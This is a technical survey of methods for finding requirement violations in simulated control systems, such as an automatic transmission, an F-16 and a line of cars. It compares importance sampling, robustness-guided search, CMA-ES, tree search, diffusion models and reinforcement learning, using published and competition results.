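Suppose a system fails when an evenly distributed input is in the top 1% of its range. If the tester draws half of the tests from that part of the range, inputs there are 50 times as likely as before, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50. About half of the tests fail, so the estimated failure probability is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is correct.

The ideal g would produce only failures, in their original proportions, and a single test would then give p exactly. But constructing it requires knowing the violating region and p in advance, so in practice g is an approximation. The number of tests required is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far g is from the ideal. This result comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and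 colleagues, 2026) refines it. Without importance sampling, D is log(1/p) and the formula gives 1/p again.

The exponential causes trouble in many dimensions because the divergences of independent coordinates add up. If g is slightly wrong in every coordinate and each contributes 0.1 to D, then e^D is about 7 with 20 coordinates, about 22,000 with 100, and about 10^52 with the 1,200 coordinates of the F-16 problem.

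Each importance weight is a product of one ratio per coordinate, so small mismatches multiply and a few weights become much larger than the rest. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes how the largest weight's share of the total approaches 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example with five samples of a process that unfolds over time, in which one sample carries nearly all the weight after only six steps, so the estimate effectively rests on a single test. Beh and colleagues prove an exact version of the condition that rules this out: the estimate converges only if the contribution of a typical failure becomes negligible compared with the total.

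The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the failures or near-failures found so far. It becomes less efficient in higher dimensions, and one remedy is to reduce the dimension first. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) identifies a low-dimensional subspace that carries most of the information about the rare event and applies the method only in that subspace.

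Falsification avoids the problem with the weights, because a tester who wants only one counterexample doesn't need them. If a fraction q of the tests drawn from g fail, the search takes 1/q simulations on average. It is hard to find a g with a large q before seeing any failures.

### Training a model to produce failures

In recent work, Delecki and colleagues try to learn such a distribution with a diffusion model, a generative neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. They first train the model on random disturbances and simulate the system under the disturbances it generates. They then lower the target robustness to a level that the lowest-scoring 30 to 50% of the samples reach, retrain the model on the samples below the previous target, and repeat until the target reaches the failure threshold.

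After 100,000 simulations, about two-thirds of the samples that the diffusion model generated for the lander and the F-16 led to failures. Running 100,000 random simulations of the lander would have had about a 5% chance of producing any failures. A method based on reinforcement learning had a higher failure rate on the lander, 91%, but its failures resembled only 3% of the reference failures, compared with 88% for the diffusion model. That method would be good enough for falsification, but not for estimating the probability of failure or learning how the system can fail.

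Methods for finding failures often miss some types. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a model whose samples caused collisions up to 21% of the time and covered 80% of the known failures, but left out some very rare ones. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a car crosses an intersection while a second car approaches from one of several directions. Collisions with cars from the north dominated the training data because they were much more frequent, and the model overlooked the other directions until the researchers trained a separate model for each. The problem also affects estimates of failure probability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that two competing importance-sampling methods gave biased estimates, and the bias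 tended to grow as failures became rarer.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the transmission. The method trains a diffusion model once on 500 or 4,000 random runs and reuses it for every requirement. A second network learns to predict robustness, and the search multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βS), where S is higher for candidates with lower predicted robustness and β sets the strength of the effect. Khandait and colleagues prove that this makes failures more likely if failures tend to have higher values of S than safe runs.

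On AT2, DiffTilt succeeded in every attempt after 6 to 11 simulations, about as many as blind sampling needs. On AT1 it failed in every attempt, even after training on 4,000 random runs, though each search had at most 46 further simulations. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues point out that most tools fail on AT1 with smooth inputs. The rarity of violations probably contributes to DiffTilt's failure, since 4,000 random runs are unlikely to include many examples of nearly full throttle with almost no braking.

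The method did much better on CCx, the minimum gap between neighbouring cars in the line. With 4,000 training runs, it found a violation in every search, after 10 to 18 simulations on average. Random sampling in the 2026 competition succeeded in seven of ten runs and used about 980 simulations per counterexample, if each failed run used its full budget. At that rate, the 4,000 training runs would have contained about four violations, so the training data alone would probably have been enough to find a counterexample for this requirement. The method therefore saves simulations only if the tester reuses the model for many requirements.

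## When the robustness score guides the search and when it misleads

Random sampling has to meet every condition for a violation at once, while a search guided by robustness scores can meet them one at a time. Suppose again that violating AT1, the 120 mph limit, takes three throttle values in the top tenth of their range and two brake values in the bottom tenth. Random tests meet all five conditions about once in 100,000 attempts. If the score drops whenever one more value enters its required tenth, a search can find each value in about ten attempts and keep it, so it needs about 50 simulations for all five.

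*Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) compares guided search with random sampling on the transmission model with step-shaped inputs. The simplest guided method in the paper, hill climbing, makes a random change to the current input and keeps it unless the robustness rises. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 102 simulations on average, while random sampling found none in ten runs of 10,000 simulations each.

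A violation has a robustness score below zero, so a search can look for one by repeatedly changing the input in ways that lower the score. This works only under certain conditions. The score has to vary with the input, because a constant score gives the search no direction. Lowering the score has to lead to a violation and not to a local minimum above zero. Small changes to the input also need to have small effects, or the score of one test is a poor guide to the scores of similar tests. AT1 broadly meets these conditions, since more throttle and less brake generally raise the speed, and the speed changes gradually, but many other requirements don't.

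### Flat ground

AT54 requires the car to stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after each shift into it. The gear is a whole number, so a tester might write "in fourth gear" as "gear is at least 3.5", which has a margin of 0.5 in fourth gear and −0.5 in third. A run that holds fourth gear for 25 seconds and one that holds it for 2.6 seconds then both score 0.5, although a slightly earlier downshift in the second run would have violated the requirement. At 2.4 seconds, the score drops to −0.5. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report such plateaus for the requirements on gear changes.

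Results for Part-X, which uses the scores to choose its tests, show what this costs. Khandait and colleagues give these figures for smooth inputs, with the mean number of simulations in successful runs in brackets:

| Requirement | Random sampling | Part-X |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (34.9) |
| AT54 | 3 of 10 (932) | 3 of 10 (862.6) |

The score made a large difference on AT1 and no measurable difference on AT54. With step-shaped inputs, every method violates AT54 easily, but the score still doesn't seem to help. Random sampling needed 47.9 simulations on average, while Part-X, which uses the score, needed 85. A plateau is an obstacle only to methods that depend on the slope of the score. FReaK, which learns a model of the car and searches the model instead, violated AT54 with smooth inputs in all ten of its runs in 2025, after 2.4 simulations on average.

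How well a guided search copes with a plateau depends on how it handles tied scores. One of Ernst and Fejlek's requirements can be violated only if the car passes 50 mph in the first ten seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next ten, and is in fourth gear at some point in the ten after that. They tried CMA-ES, a widely used method that draws batches of tests from a bell curve, then moves and reshapes the curve towards the best scores. It failed in all ten runs, and it almost always stopped at once because neighbouring tests had identical scores. Hill climbing succeeded in six runs. It accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it can move across a plateau.

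The robustness score can also be flat when a late input cancels the effect of earlier ones. Akazaki and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that receives a series of numbers between −1 and 1. It goes up by one if the number is within 0.2 of zero and otherwise resets to zero. If there are six inputs and the final count must not exceed five, a violation requires all six to be close to zero. But if the last one is not, the final count is zero whatever the first five were, so the score is the same however many of them were close to zero.

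### How one quantity hides another

The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, even when they are in different units. Take a requirement that the engine speed must always stay below 4,750 rpm and the road speed below 120 mph, and compare two runs:

| | Peak engine speed (margin) | Peak road speed (margin) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4,720 (30) | 95 (25) | 25 |
| Run B | 4,000 (750) | 98 (22) | 22 |

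Run A is within 1% of breaking the engine limit, and run B isn't close to either limit. But run B has the lower score, so a search would build on run B. Road-speed margins are in tens, while engine-speed margins are often in hundreds or thousands. "And" keeps the smaller margin, so the score usually reflects only the road speed. "Or" keeps the larger margin, so the score usually reflects only the engine speed. Researchers call this the scale problem.

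AT6a, one of the standard requirements, has the second form. The car violates it by reaching 35 mph in the first four seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers:

max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 35 − peak road speed in the first 4 seconds).

If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm, the score is 400 regardless of the car's speed. The search therefore first finds inputs that slow the engine. One way to do this is to release the throttle, which also slows the car.

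Ernst and Fejlek isolated the effect by changing the score without making the requirement harder to violate. Their original requirement was that whenever the engine reaches 4,770 rpm, it must stay above 1,000 rpm for the next second. CMA-ES found a violation in 12 of 50 runs of 2,500 simulations each. They then used "and" to add a second requirement about road speed. Every input that violates the original requirement also violates the combined one, but CMA-ES found no violation of the combined requirement in any of 50 runs.

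The tool ForeSee avoids comparing margins. It selects one part of the formula, computes the margin of that part, and evaluates the rest only as true or false. Suppose it selects A:

| Formula | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | the margin of A | minus infinity (already violated) |
| A or B | plus infinity (already satisfied) | the margin of A |

A negative score still means a violation. In the example above, selecting the engine speed gives run A a score of 30 and run B a score of 750, so the search builds on run A.

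The best part to select is usually unknown in advance, so ForeSee searches for it too. It runs CMA-ES briefly on each part, records how far the score fell relative to its highest value, and allocates more simulations to the parts with the largest relative drops, while still returning to the others occasionally.

In 2021, ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements for three models, with 30 runs per requirement and 15 minutes per run. Both tools used CMA-ES. ForeSee found violations more often for 25 of the requirements, by a large margin for 15 of them. It did much worse on one requirement, which is violated only when several hard-to-violate parts are violated together, so no single part is a good guide for the search.

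The developers also multiplied some of the signals by powers of ten, in both the model and the requirement. On two requirements, Breach's results ranged from success in almost every run to failure in all of them, depending on the factor, while ForeSee's results hardly changed. Converting all the signals to a similar scale does not reliably fix the problem. For a requirement that limited both road speed and engine speed, Breach did worst when both speeds had values in the thousands.

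The 2026 competition shows a smaller benefit. These are the mean numbers of simulations with step-shaped inputs, and every run succeeded:

| Requirement | Random sampling | Part-X | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT6a | 156.6 | 153.7 | 108.2 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 307.9 | 252.4 |
| AT6c | 326.8 | 334.4 | 149.4 |
| All three joined by "and" | 149.0 | 106.9 | 163.2 |

Part-X, which uses ordinary robustness, was not consistently faster than random sampling. This is what one would expect if the engine speed hides the road speed in the robustness score. ForeSee was faster than both on the three separate requirements. But with ten runs, each average could easily be off by 30%, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

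### Dead ends and sudden jumps

A search can also reach a local minimum, a point where every small change raises the score although a violation exists elsewhere. Suppose a gentle start in the AT6a problem keeps the engine just below 3,000 rpm and gets the car to 30 mph in four seconds, for a score of 5. Slightly more throttle makes the car faster, but if it also takes the engine to 3,050 rpm, the score rises to 50. A search that accepts only lower scores rejects this change, even if a different pattern of throttle and gear changes would have led to a violation.

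Switching adds jumps to the robustness score. For example, slightly more throttle can trigger or prevent a gear change, which alters the rest of the run. Part-X handles jumps better because it models each region of the search space separately, so it assumes only that the score is locally continuous.

Ernst and Fejlek's results for five cars driving in a line show how much worse a search can do when it follows the score. Their random walk changes its current input in the same way as hill climbing but keeps every change, whatever the score. The table groups 12 of their 18 requirements by type and gives the total successes for each type, with ten runs per requirement.

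| Requirements | Hill climbing | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between two neighbouring cars must stay below 120 (4 requirements) | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| A gap must exceed 12 or 15 at some point in every 30 seconds, in some cases with an alternative condition (8 requirements) | 29 of 80 | 73 of 80 |

Using the score took the search from almost certain failure to certain success on the first group, but the search did worse with it on the second. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random walk had 10,000 simulations and hill climbing had 2,500. Still, on three of the eight requirements, hill climbing failed in every run while the random walk succeeded in 26 of 30. Flat regions of the score can't easily explain this, since hill climbing accepts moves that leave the score unchanged. Local minima are the more likely cause, although Ernst and Fejlek don't examine the individual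 failures.

### Repairing the score

One repair is to replace the strict minimum with a smooth blend, so that more than one margin counts. A common formula for two margins a and b is

soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)),

where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. With k = 0.1, run A in the earlier example scores 20.3 and run B scores 22.0, so the search now prefers the run that nearly broke the engine limit. But the repair is fragile. If run A's engine margin had been 100 rpm instead of 30, its score would have been almost exactly 25 and the search would have preferred run B again. The soft minimum can also be negative when both margins are positive (two margins of 5 give −1.9), so the tool has to check any apparent violation against the ordinary score.

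Smoothing the minimum doesn't help when a gear signal's margin is 0.5 throughout, but time robustness can. It measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. If a stay in fourth gear must last 2.5 seconds, time robustness would be 0.1 seconds for a stay of 2.6 seconds and 22.5 seconds for a stay of 25 seconds, which gives the search a slope to follow. Akazaki and colleagues note that time robustness sometimes gives the search a smoother function to minimize, and they cite earlier work that combines it with ordinary robustness.

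Akazaki and colleagues propose giving the search information about which earlier events a violation depends on. For the counter, they add an intermediate requirement at each step that the counter has already reset by then. The final count can exceed the limit only if the run violates all of these requirements as well, so the search can now use information from the early inputs even when a later one prevents the violation. Someone has to supply these dependencies or derive them from the model or the formula, and Akazaki and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

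The competition tool CRLFal computes causal information automatically. During a run, it calculates how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation and uses the result as the reward for reinforcement learning. In 2026, using step-shaped inputs and limited to 100 simulations per run, it found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.7 simulations on average. On AT6b it needed 53.3 simulations, compared with 472.2 for random sampling. The results don't separate the effect of the causal information from that of the learning method.

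### Scores written by hand

An engineer who knows where a violation is likely to be can write a score that points there. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, introduced the tool ATheNA for this purpose. It minimises

p × (robustness) + (1 − p) × (hand-written score),

where p is a weight between 0 and 1. Their example for AT1 uses the average brake minus the average throttle, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.5. The search stops only when the robustness itself is negative, so a bad hand-written score can waste simulations but can't produce a false counterexample.

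On 39 combinations of requirements and input formats, two versions of the tool found 7.9% to 12.1% more violating tests than searches that used only robustness or only the hand-written score. Formica and colleagues also warn that hand-written scores are biased and may concentrate the search where there are no violations.

For the 2026 competition, ATheNA's team set the weight of robustness to zero for both AT51 and AT54, so the automatic score had no influence on where the search went. For AT51, the hand-written score added heavy braking to the throttle pattern described earlier (35%, 0%, 50%). For AT54, it favoured throttle values that form an upward arc and brake values that form a downward one. The results were mixed:

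| Requirement | Inputs | Random sampling | ATheNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 | smooth | 1 of 10 (923) | 5 of 10 (390.2) |
| AT51 | steps | 10 of 10 (20.5) | 10 of 10 (85.9) |
| AT54 | smooth | 3 of 10 (932) | 0 of 10 |
| AT54 | steps | 10 of 10 (47.9) | 10 of 10 (119.0) |

The hand-written score seems to have helped in only one of the four cases. The team used the same scores for both input formats, although throttle values that produce a quick downshift with smooth signals may not do so with steps. On AT54 with smooth inputs, the difference of three successes to none could be chance, but a score that steers the search toward the wrong inputs would also be expected to produce it.

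A search may fail even when its score points the right way. For AT1, ATheNA's hand-written score favoured high throttle and low brake, where the known counterexample lies, and robustness had a weight of 0.4. ATheNA still found no violation in any of its 20 runs across the two formats, possibly because the hand-written score depended only on the lowest throttle value and the highest brake value, so improving any other value did not improve the score. The search algorithm may also be a cause, since Part-X found a violation of AT1 in every run using robustness alone.

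### Covering the outputs without a score

Ernst and Fejlek propose leaving the score out of the search altogether and trying to make the system behave in as many different ways as possible. Their method, output space exploration, keeps a library of all the runs so far and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random target in the space of outputs, such as a speed of 90 mph at second 12.
2. Find the earlier run whose output comes closest to the target.
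3. Change that run's input at random.
4. Simulate the new input and add the run to the library.

Runs with unusual outputs are the closest match for a larger share of the possible targets, so the method picks them more often and keeps exploring unfamiliar behaviour. This tendency is the Voronoi bias of the paper's title. Some targets have two or three points at different times, because a violation may depend on the shape of the whole signal. For example, one requirement is violated only if the output rises above 6 and falls below −6 in the same run. The method found a violation in all ten trials, but found none in a separate test with single-point targets.

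They compared the methods on 40 requirements for the transmission, 18 for the line of cars and 16 for a simple integrator, a system whose output adds up its input over time. With ten runs per requirement, the numbers of successes were:

| Search | Uses robustness | Transmission (of 400) | Cars (of 180) | Integrator (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output space exploration | no | 385 | 175 | 143 |
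| The same changes, applied to a randomly chosen earlier run | no | 323 | 117 | 56 |
| Random sampling that favours simple, extreme inputs | no | 359 | 179 | 147 |
| Uniform random sampling | no | 237 | 36 | 34 |
| Hill climbing | yes | 382 | 129 | 160 |
| CMA-ES | yes | 367 | 98 | 157 |

The second row shows that the choice of which run to change matters, since the method did much worse without that choice. The third row shows that sampling simple inputs with extreme values, rather than covering the outputs, can also work well without a score. It did slightly better on the cars and the integrator, and was often faster. It did worse on the transmission, where it never violated one requirement that output space exploration violated in six of ten runs.

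The simulation budgets favour output space exploration when the tester has many requirements and hill climbing when there is only one. Output space exploration used one set of 10,000 simulations to check all 40 transmission requirements, while hill climbing started again for each one and used about 12,700 in total. For a single requirement, hill climbing was allowed at most 2,500 simulations and needed about 320 on average. Ernst and Fejlek chose which outputs to explore (the car's speed and the first car's position) after trying the alternatives on the same benchmarks, which probably improved their results somewhat.

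Hill climbing found a violation of every integrator requirement in every run. Output space exploration had its clearest advantage over hill climbing on the cars, where the robustness score was often misleading. Ernst and Fejlek conclude that a generally successful tool needs both optimisation and exploration.

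## Dividing simulations between new regions and promising ones

A search with a fixed number of simulations can use each one for either exploration or exploitation. Exploration means testing parts of the search space that have had few tests so far, and exploitation means refining tests that already came close to a violation. A search that does only one of them can easily fail.

Suppose a test is a single number between 0 and 1, the budget is 200 simulations, and going downhill from any starting point to the bottom of its valley takes 20 simulations. Between 0 and 0.8, the robustness forms a broad valley whose lowest point is 5. The robustness climbs to 30 at 0.8, drops steeply to just below zero at 0.9, and climbs again. Only tests in a strip 0.002 wide around 0.9 violate the requirement.

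| Strategy | Chance of finding the violation |
|---|---|
| Start at one random point and only go downhill | 20% |
| Run 200 random tests and ignore the scores | 33% |
| Start at ten random points and go downhill from each | 89% |

Pure exploitation fails whenever it starts in the broad valley, and a larger budget doesn't help, because the bottom of that valley is a local minimum. Pure exploration gains nothing from a test at 0.89, even though that test is on the slope leading to the violation. Ten short descents do much better, because only one has to start in the right valley.

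Random restarts lose this advantage when the search space has many dimensions. If the right valley covers a fifth of the range of each of ten coordinates, a random start has a 0.2^10 chance of landing in it, or about one in ten million. The search then needs a better way to choose where to start and when to move on.

### Even coverage and simulated annealing

Exploration works slightly better when the tests are evenly spread. In the example, 200 tests at equal intervals would have a 40% chance of hitting the strip instead of 33%, and 500 would be certain to hit it. When there are several coordinates, testers often use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each coordinate's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. This covers each coordinate evenly, but not every combination of values.

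Evenly spread tests become sparse as the dimension grows. If 1,500 tests divide a space in n dimensions equally, each represents a cube whose side is 1500^(−1/n) of the range. That is 9% in three dimensions, 48% in ten, and 83% in the 40 dimensions of the line of cars. One alternative that needs little computation is to favour the edges of the space. In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) developed line-search falsification, which prioritises extreme values because they often violate requirements.

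Simulated annealing, the algorithm behind the competition tool ATheNA, adds exploration to hill climbing. It makes a random change to the current test and always keeps the change if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

e^(−Δ/T).

The temperature T starts high and gradually falls. At T = 10, the search accepts a rise of 5 about 61% of the time, so it wanders widely. At T = 1, it accepts the same rise only 0.7% of the time, so it mostly goes downhill. Climbing out of the broad valley in the example takes a total rise of 25. If the search climbs in five steps of 5, the chance that it accepts all five is 8% at T = 10 and about one in 72 billion at T = 1. If the temperature falls before the search has left the valley, only a restart from a new point is likely to help.

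Random changes also improve a test less often as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the score depends only on the distance to the lowest point, and the search takes a step of exactly that length in a random direction. This step brings the search closer 25% of the time in three dimensions, but only about 1% of the time in twenty. Shorter steps succeed more often but make less progress, so the search needs more simulations either way.

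### A cloud of tests that changes shape

CMA-ES learns which directions are worth trying. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, describe a simplified version of each round:

1. Draw a batch of tests from a normal distribution, which forms a cloud around a central test.
2. Simulate the tests and rank them by robustness.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to the average of the best tests.
4. Recompute the spread of the cloud, and the correlations between its coordinates, from the same tests.

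If the best tests in a batch combine high throttle with low brake, the cloud stretches in that direction and later batches contain more such combinations. As the cloud shrinks, the search usually moves from exploring new regions to concentrating on a promising one. It can still settle in a local minimum and miss a better one elsewhere, and a common remedy is to restart with a larger batch.

The shape of the cloud in n dimensions depends on n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or 6 in three dimensions, 55 in ten and 820 in forty. A standard rule sets the batch size at 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, which gives 15 tests in forty dimensions. The algorithm usually uses only the better half of each batch, so it must update 820 numbers from about seven tests. The full algorithm therefore combines information from many batches, but a budget of 1,500 simulations allows only 100 batches.

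BEACON combines CMA-ES with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test using a statistical model learned from earlier tests. It searches inside a box, then draws a new box that extends one standard deviation in each direction from the average of the best tests. Yancosek and Baheri report that BEACON found more counterexamples than Bayesian optimisation alone and needed far fewer simulations than CMA-ES.

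Shrinking a box in this way can quickly rule out a lot of space. Even if the score gave no useful information and the best tests were spread evenly over the whole range, the new box would cover only 58% of each coordinate's range. That keeps 19% of the space in three dimensions, but only one part in 59,049 in twenty.

### A tree of input choices

The methods described so far treat a test as a list of numbers and ignore their order in time. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) uses that order to arrange the tests in a tree. It divides the run into K time segments and each input's range into a few intervals. With two intervals each for throttle and brake, every point in the tree has four branches, one for each combination. A path from the root to the bottom specifies an interval for every input in every segment.

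On each visit, the method follows promising branches down the tree until it reaches a point with an untried branch. It adds that branch and runs a hill-climbing search that keeps the segments chosen so far within their intervals but leaves later segments free. The lowest robustness found becomes the new branch's score, and each point above it takes the lowest score among its branches. The tree does most of the exploration, and the hill climbing does most of the exploitation.

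To choose between existing branches, the method adapts a rule called UCB1, originally designed for repeated choices between options with unknown average rewards. UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times that option was chosen. The second term is large for options with few tries. Zhang and colleagues replace the average reward with a score based on robustness and add a constant c to control the amount of exploration:

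(1 − R/R_max) + c × √(2 ln N / n).

Here R is the lowest robustness found through the branch and R_max is the highest value of R in the tree.

Suppose R_max is 40, c is 0.2, and a point with two branches has had 20 visits:

| Branch | Visits | Lowest robustness | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The rule picks B because B has had only two visits, even though A has the lower robustness. If B's score doesn't improve, the rule picks it three more times and then returns to A. With c = 0, the rule would have kept picking A.

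The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of time segments. With four branches per segment, there are 1,024 paths for five segments and about a trillion for twenty. A single point in the tree can also have too many branches if the tester divides the inputs finely, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that adds branches to a point as the search visits it more often. They report that the tree search can be especially useful for finding rare counterexamples.

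ForeSee uses the same kind of rule, with c = 0.2, but its tree branches over the parts of the requirement instead of the time segments. Each visit runs ten batches of CMA-ES. With 15 tests per batch, a visit would take 150 simulations, so a budget of 1,500 simulations would allow only ten visits.

### Extending unfinished runs

A rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot motion planning, saves the states the system has reached and continues from them. It picks a random target state, finds the closest saved state, and simulates a short stretch from there with a new input. It then adds the final state of that stretch to the tree. Output space exploration, Ernst and Fejlek's method, chooses earlier runs in a similar way but simulates each changed run from the beginning.

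Continuing from a saved state can take much less simulation time than starting a new run. If a full run lasts 100 seconds and each extension lasts five, an extension takes about a twentieth of the time. But the simulator has to be able to save its complete state, including anything stored in the controller's memory, and resume from it.

For these trees, the dimension of the system's state matters more than that of the input signal. The transmission model has only two continuous state variables, so a tree can cover its states fairly densely. The F-16 has 16, so most random targets will be far from every saved state or physically impossible to reach. Requirements about duration add more variables. For example, to tell whether the car has stayed in second gear for 2.5 seconds, the search also has to record when the car shifted into that gear.

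### Why "always" is easier than "eventually"

Methods that build the input in time order have to score a run before it has finished. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) proposes applying an ordinary search method to one time interval after another, extending the input found so far. Whether this helps depends on how well the score of an unfinished run predicts the final score.

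The "always" operator takes the lowest margin in its time window, so extending a run can never raise the score. If a car has reached 112 mph by second 10, the final robustness of AT1, which sets a 120 mph limit, will be at most 8. The search therefore keeps its early progress and can concentrate on the next segment. An early input can still hinder later progress, for instance if a burst of speed leaves the car in a gear that limits its later acceleration.

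The score for "eventually" is the highest margin reached during the run, so extending a run can never lower it. Suppose the vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal within 100 seconds stays 50 feet away for the first 10 seconds. Its score so far is −40, but it still has 90 seconds to get there. It violates the requirement only if it stays more than 10 feet away for all 100 seconds, so a low early score does not guarantee a violation. A search that picks the first segment with the lowest score would send the vehicle as far from the goal as possible, perhaps onto a road that leads straight back to it.

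### Choosing the input as the run unfolds

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied this to the transmission model in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes the car's speed, engine speed and gear, chooses the throttle and brake for the next step, and receives a reward. If a full run produces no violation, the simulation restarts, but the agent keeps what it has learned.

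Their method covers requirements of the form "always φ", where φ depends on a limited stretch of time. The reward at each step is

e^(−ρ) − 1,

where ρ is the robustness of φ at that moment. A margin of 1 gives a reward of −0.63, a margin of 0 gives 0, and a violation by 1 gives 1.72. The exponential makes the moment closest to a violation dominate the total, much as in the soft minimum. It also makes the reward sensitive to units. Margins of 10 and 60 mph both give almost exactly −1, so the agent can hardly tell them apart unless the tester rescales the speed.

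An agent that reacts to the current state doesn't need a separate set of parameters for each time step, and what it learns at second 5 may still help at second 20. But more steps make it harder to tell which earlier action led to a reward. For three of the nine requirements, the agents performed badly with one-second steps and did not finish within five days, so Akazaki and colleagues used only steps of five or ten seconds.

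They compared two learning methods, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. Each method had 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations, including those used for learning. The table gives the success rates for four requirements, with the median number of simulations in brackets (failed attempts count as 200).

| Requirement | A3C | DDQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
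|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed must always stay below a limit | 65% (125) | 100% (63) | 0% (200) | 0% (200) |
| After shifting into first gear, the car must stay in it for a second | 75% (67.5) | 10% (200) | 20% (200) | 85% (26.5) |
| The speed must leave a certain band at some point in every 25 seconds | 80% (72) | 95% (52) | 90% (83) | 75% (21) |
| The car must be in fourth gear, or its engine speed below a limit, at some point in every 20 seconds | 95% (46) | 100% (12) | 15% (200) | 5% (200) |

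Learning had a clear advantage on the speed limit, where early progress is permanent. The last two requirements both contain an "eventually", yet learning made a large difference on only one of them, so the type of requirement is only a rough guide to whether learning helps. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that DDQN did poorly on the gear requirement because it tends to choose extreme inputs, which don't violate that requirement. The table also leaves out some of the effort, since they tried several step lengths for each method and reported the best.

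### A reward for the current moment

Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the theory behind the causal rewards that the competition tool CRLFal uses. An ordinary monitor tracks the best robustness an unfinished run can still achieve. In their example, a vehicle's speed must always stay below 10. It passes 10 at second 20 and reaches 15 at second 30, so the monitor drops to −5. The monitor stays at −5 even when the speed falls below 10 and later rises above 10 again.

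The violation causation distance instead measures how close the current moment is to contributing to a violation. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the current speed, so it changes whenever the speed does. If an agent took a car to 110 mph, then 90, then 105 under a limit of 120, the ordinary monitor would show 10 each time, while the causation distance would show 10, 30 and 15. From the causation distance, the agent can tell that slowing to 90 moved the car further from a violation.

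For a simple speed limit, this distance is the same as the margin Akazaki and colleagues used in their reward, but the two differ for more complicated requirements. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must start to slow down within 5 seconds whenever its speed exceeds 10. A moment counts towards a violation only if the speed has exceeded 10, the car has failed to slow down for the full 5 seconds, and it is still not slowing down. Each condition has a margin, and the distance is the largest of the three. At second 30 in their example, the margins are −3, −3 and −5, so the distance is −3 and that moment is part of the cause. By second 35, the car is slowing down and the distance is +5.

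In CRLFal, one neural network chooses the inputs and a second estimates the total reward that will follow from each choice. Khandait and colleagues imply, but don't state, that CRLFal's budget of 100 simulations per attempt includes the ones used for training. In their description, the agent learns during the search, which ends at the first counterexample or when the budget runs out.

### The requirement that random sampling never violated

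That requirement, CC4, is that the gap between the last two cars in the line must stay at 8 or more for five seconds at some point in every 30-second window. To violate it, the gap has to drop below 8 at least once in every five-second stretch for 35 seconds. CC2, the easier requirement on the same gap, is only that it must reach 15 in each window. These are the 2026 results with step-shaped inputs, with the mean number of simulations in successful runs in brackets:

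| Search | CC2 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 of 10 (12.4) | 0 of 10 |
| Part-X | 10 of 10 (17.8) | 0 of 10 |
| ATheNA | 10 of 10 (83.5) | 1 of 10 (557) |
| ForeSee | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (522.8) |
| CRLFal | 10 of 10 (4.2) | 8 of 10 (43.6) |

CRLFal needed about 70 simulations per counterexample on CC4 and ForeSee needed about 900, assuming the failed runs used their full budgets. FalCAuN also reported violations of CC4 in all ten runs with the other input format, but the independent checker did not confirm them.

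Random sampling does better than ForeSee on CC2 and worse on CC4. In Ernst and Fejlek's tests, hill climbing often failed on CC2 and other gap requirements while a random walk succeeded, and ForeSee's CMA-ES may run into the same local minima. On CC4, violations are too rare to find by chance, so following the score is worthwhile even if it is sometimes misleading. ForeSee's tree probably contributed little to its success on CC4, because the requirement contains only one comparison and so has no parts to choose between.

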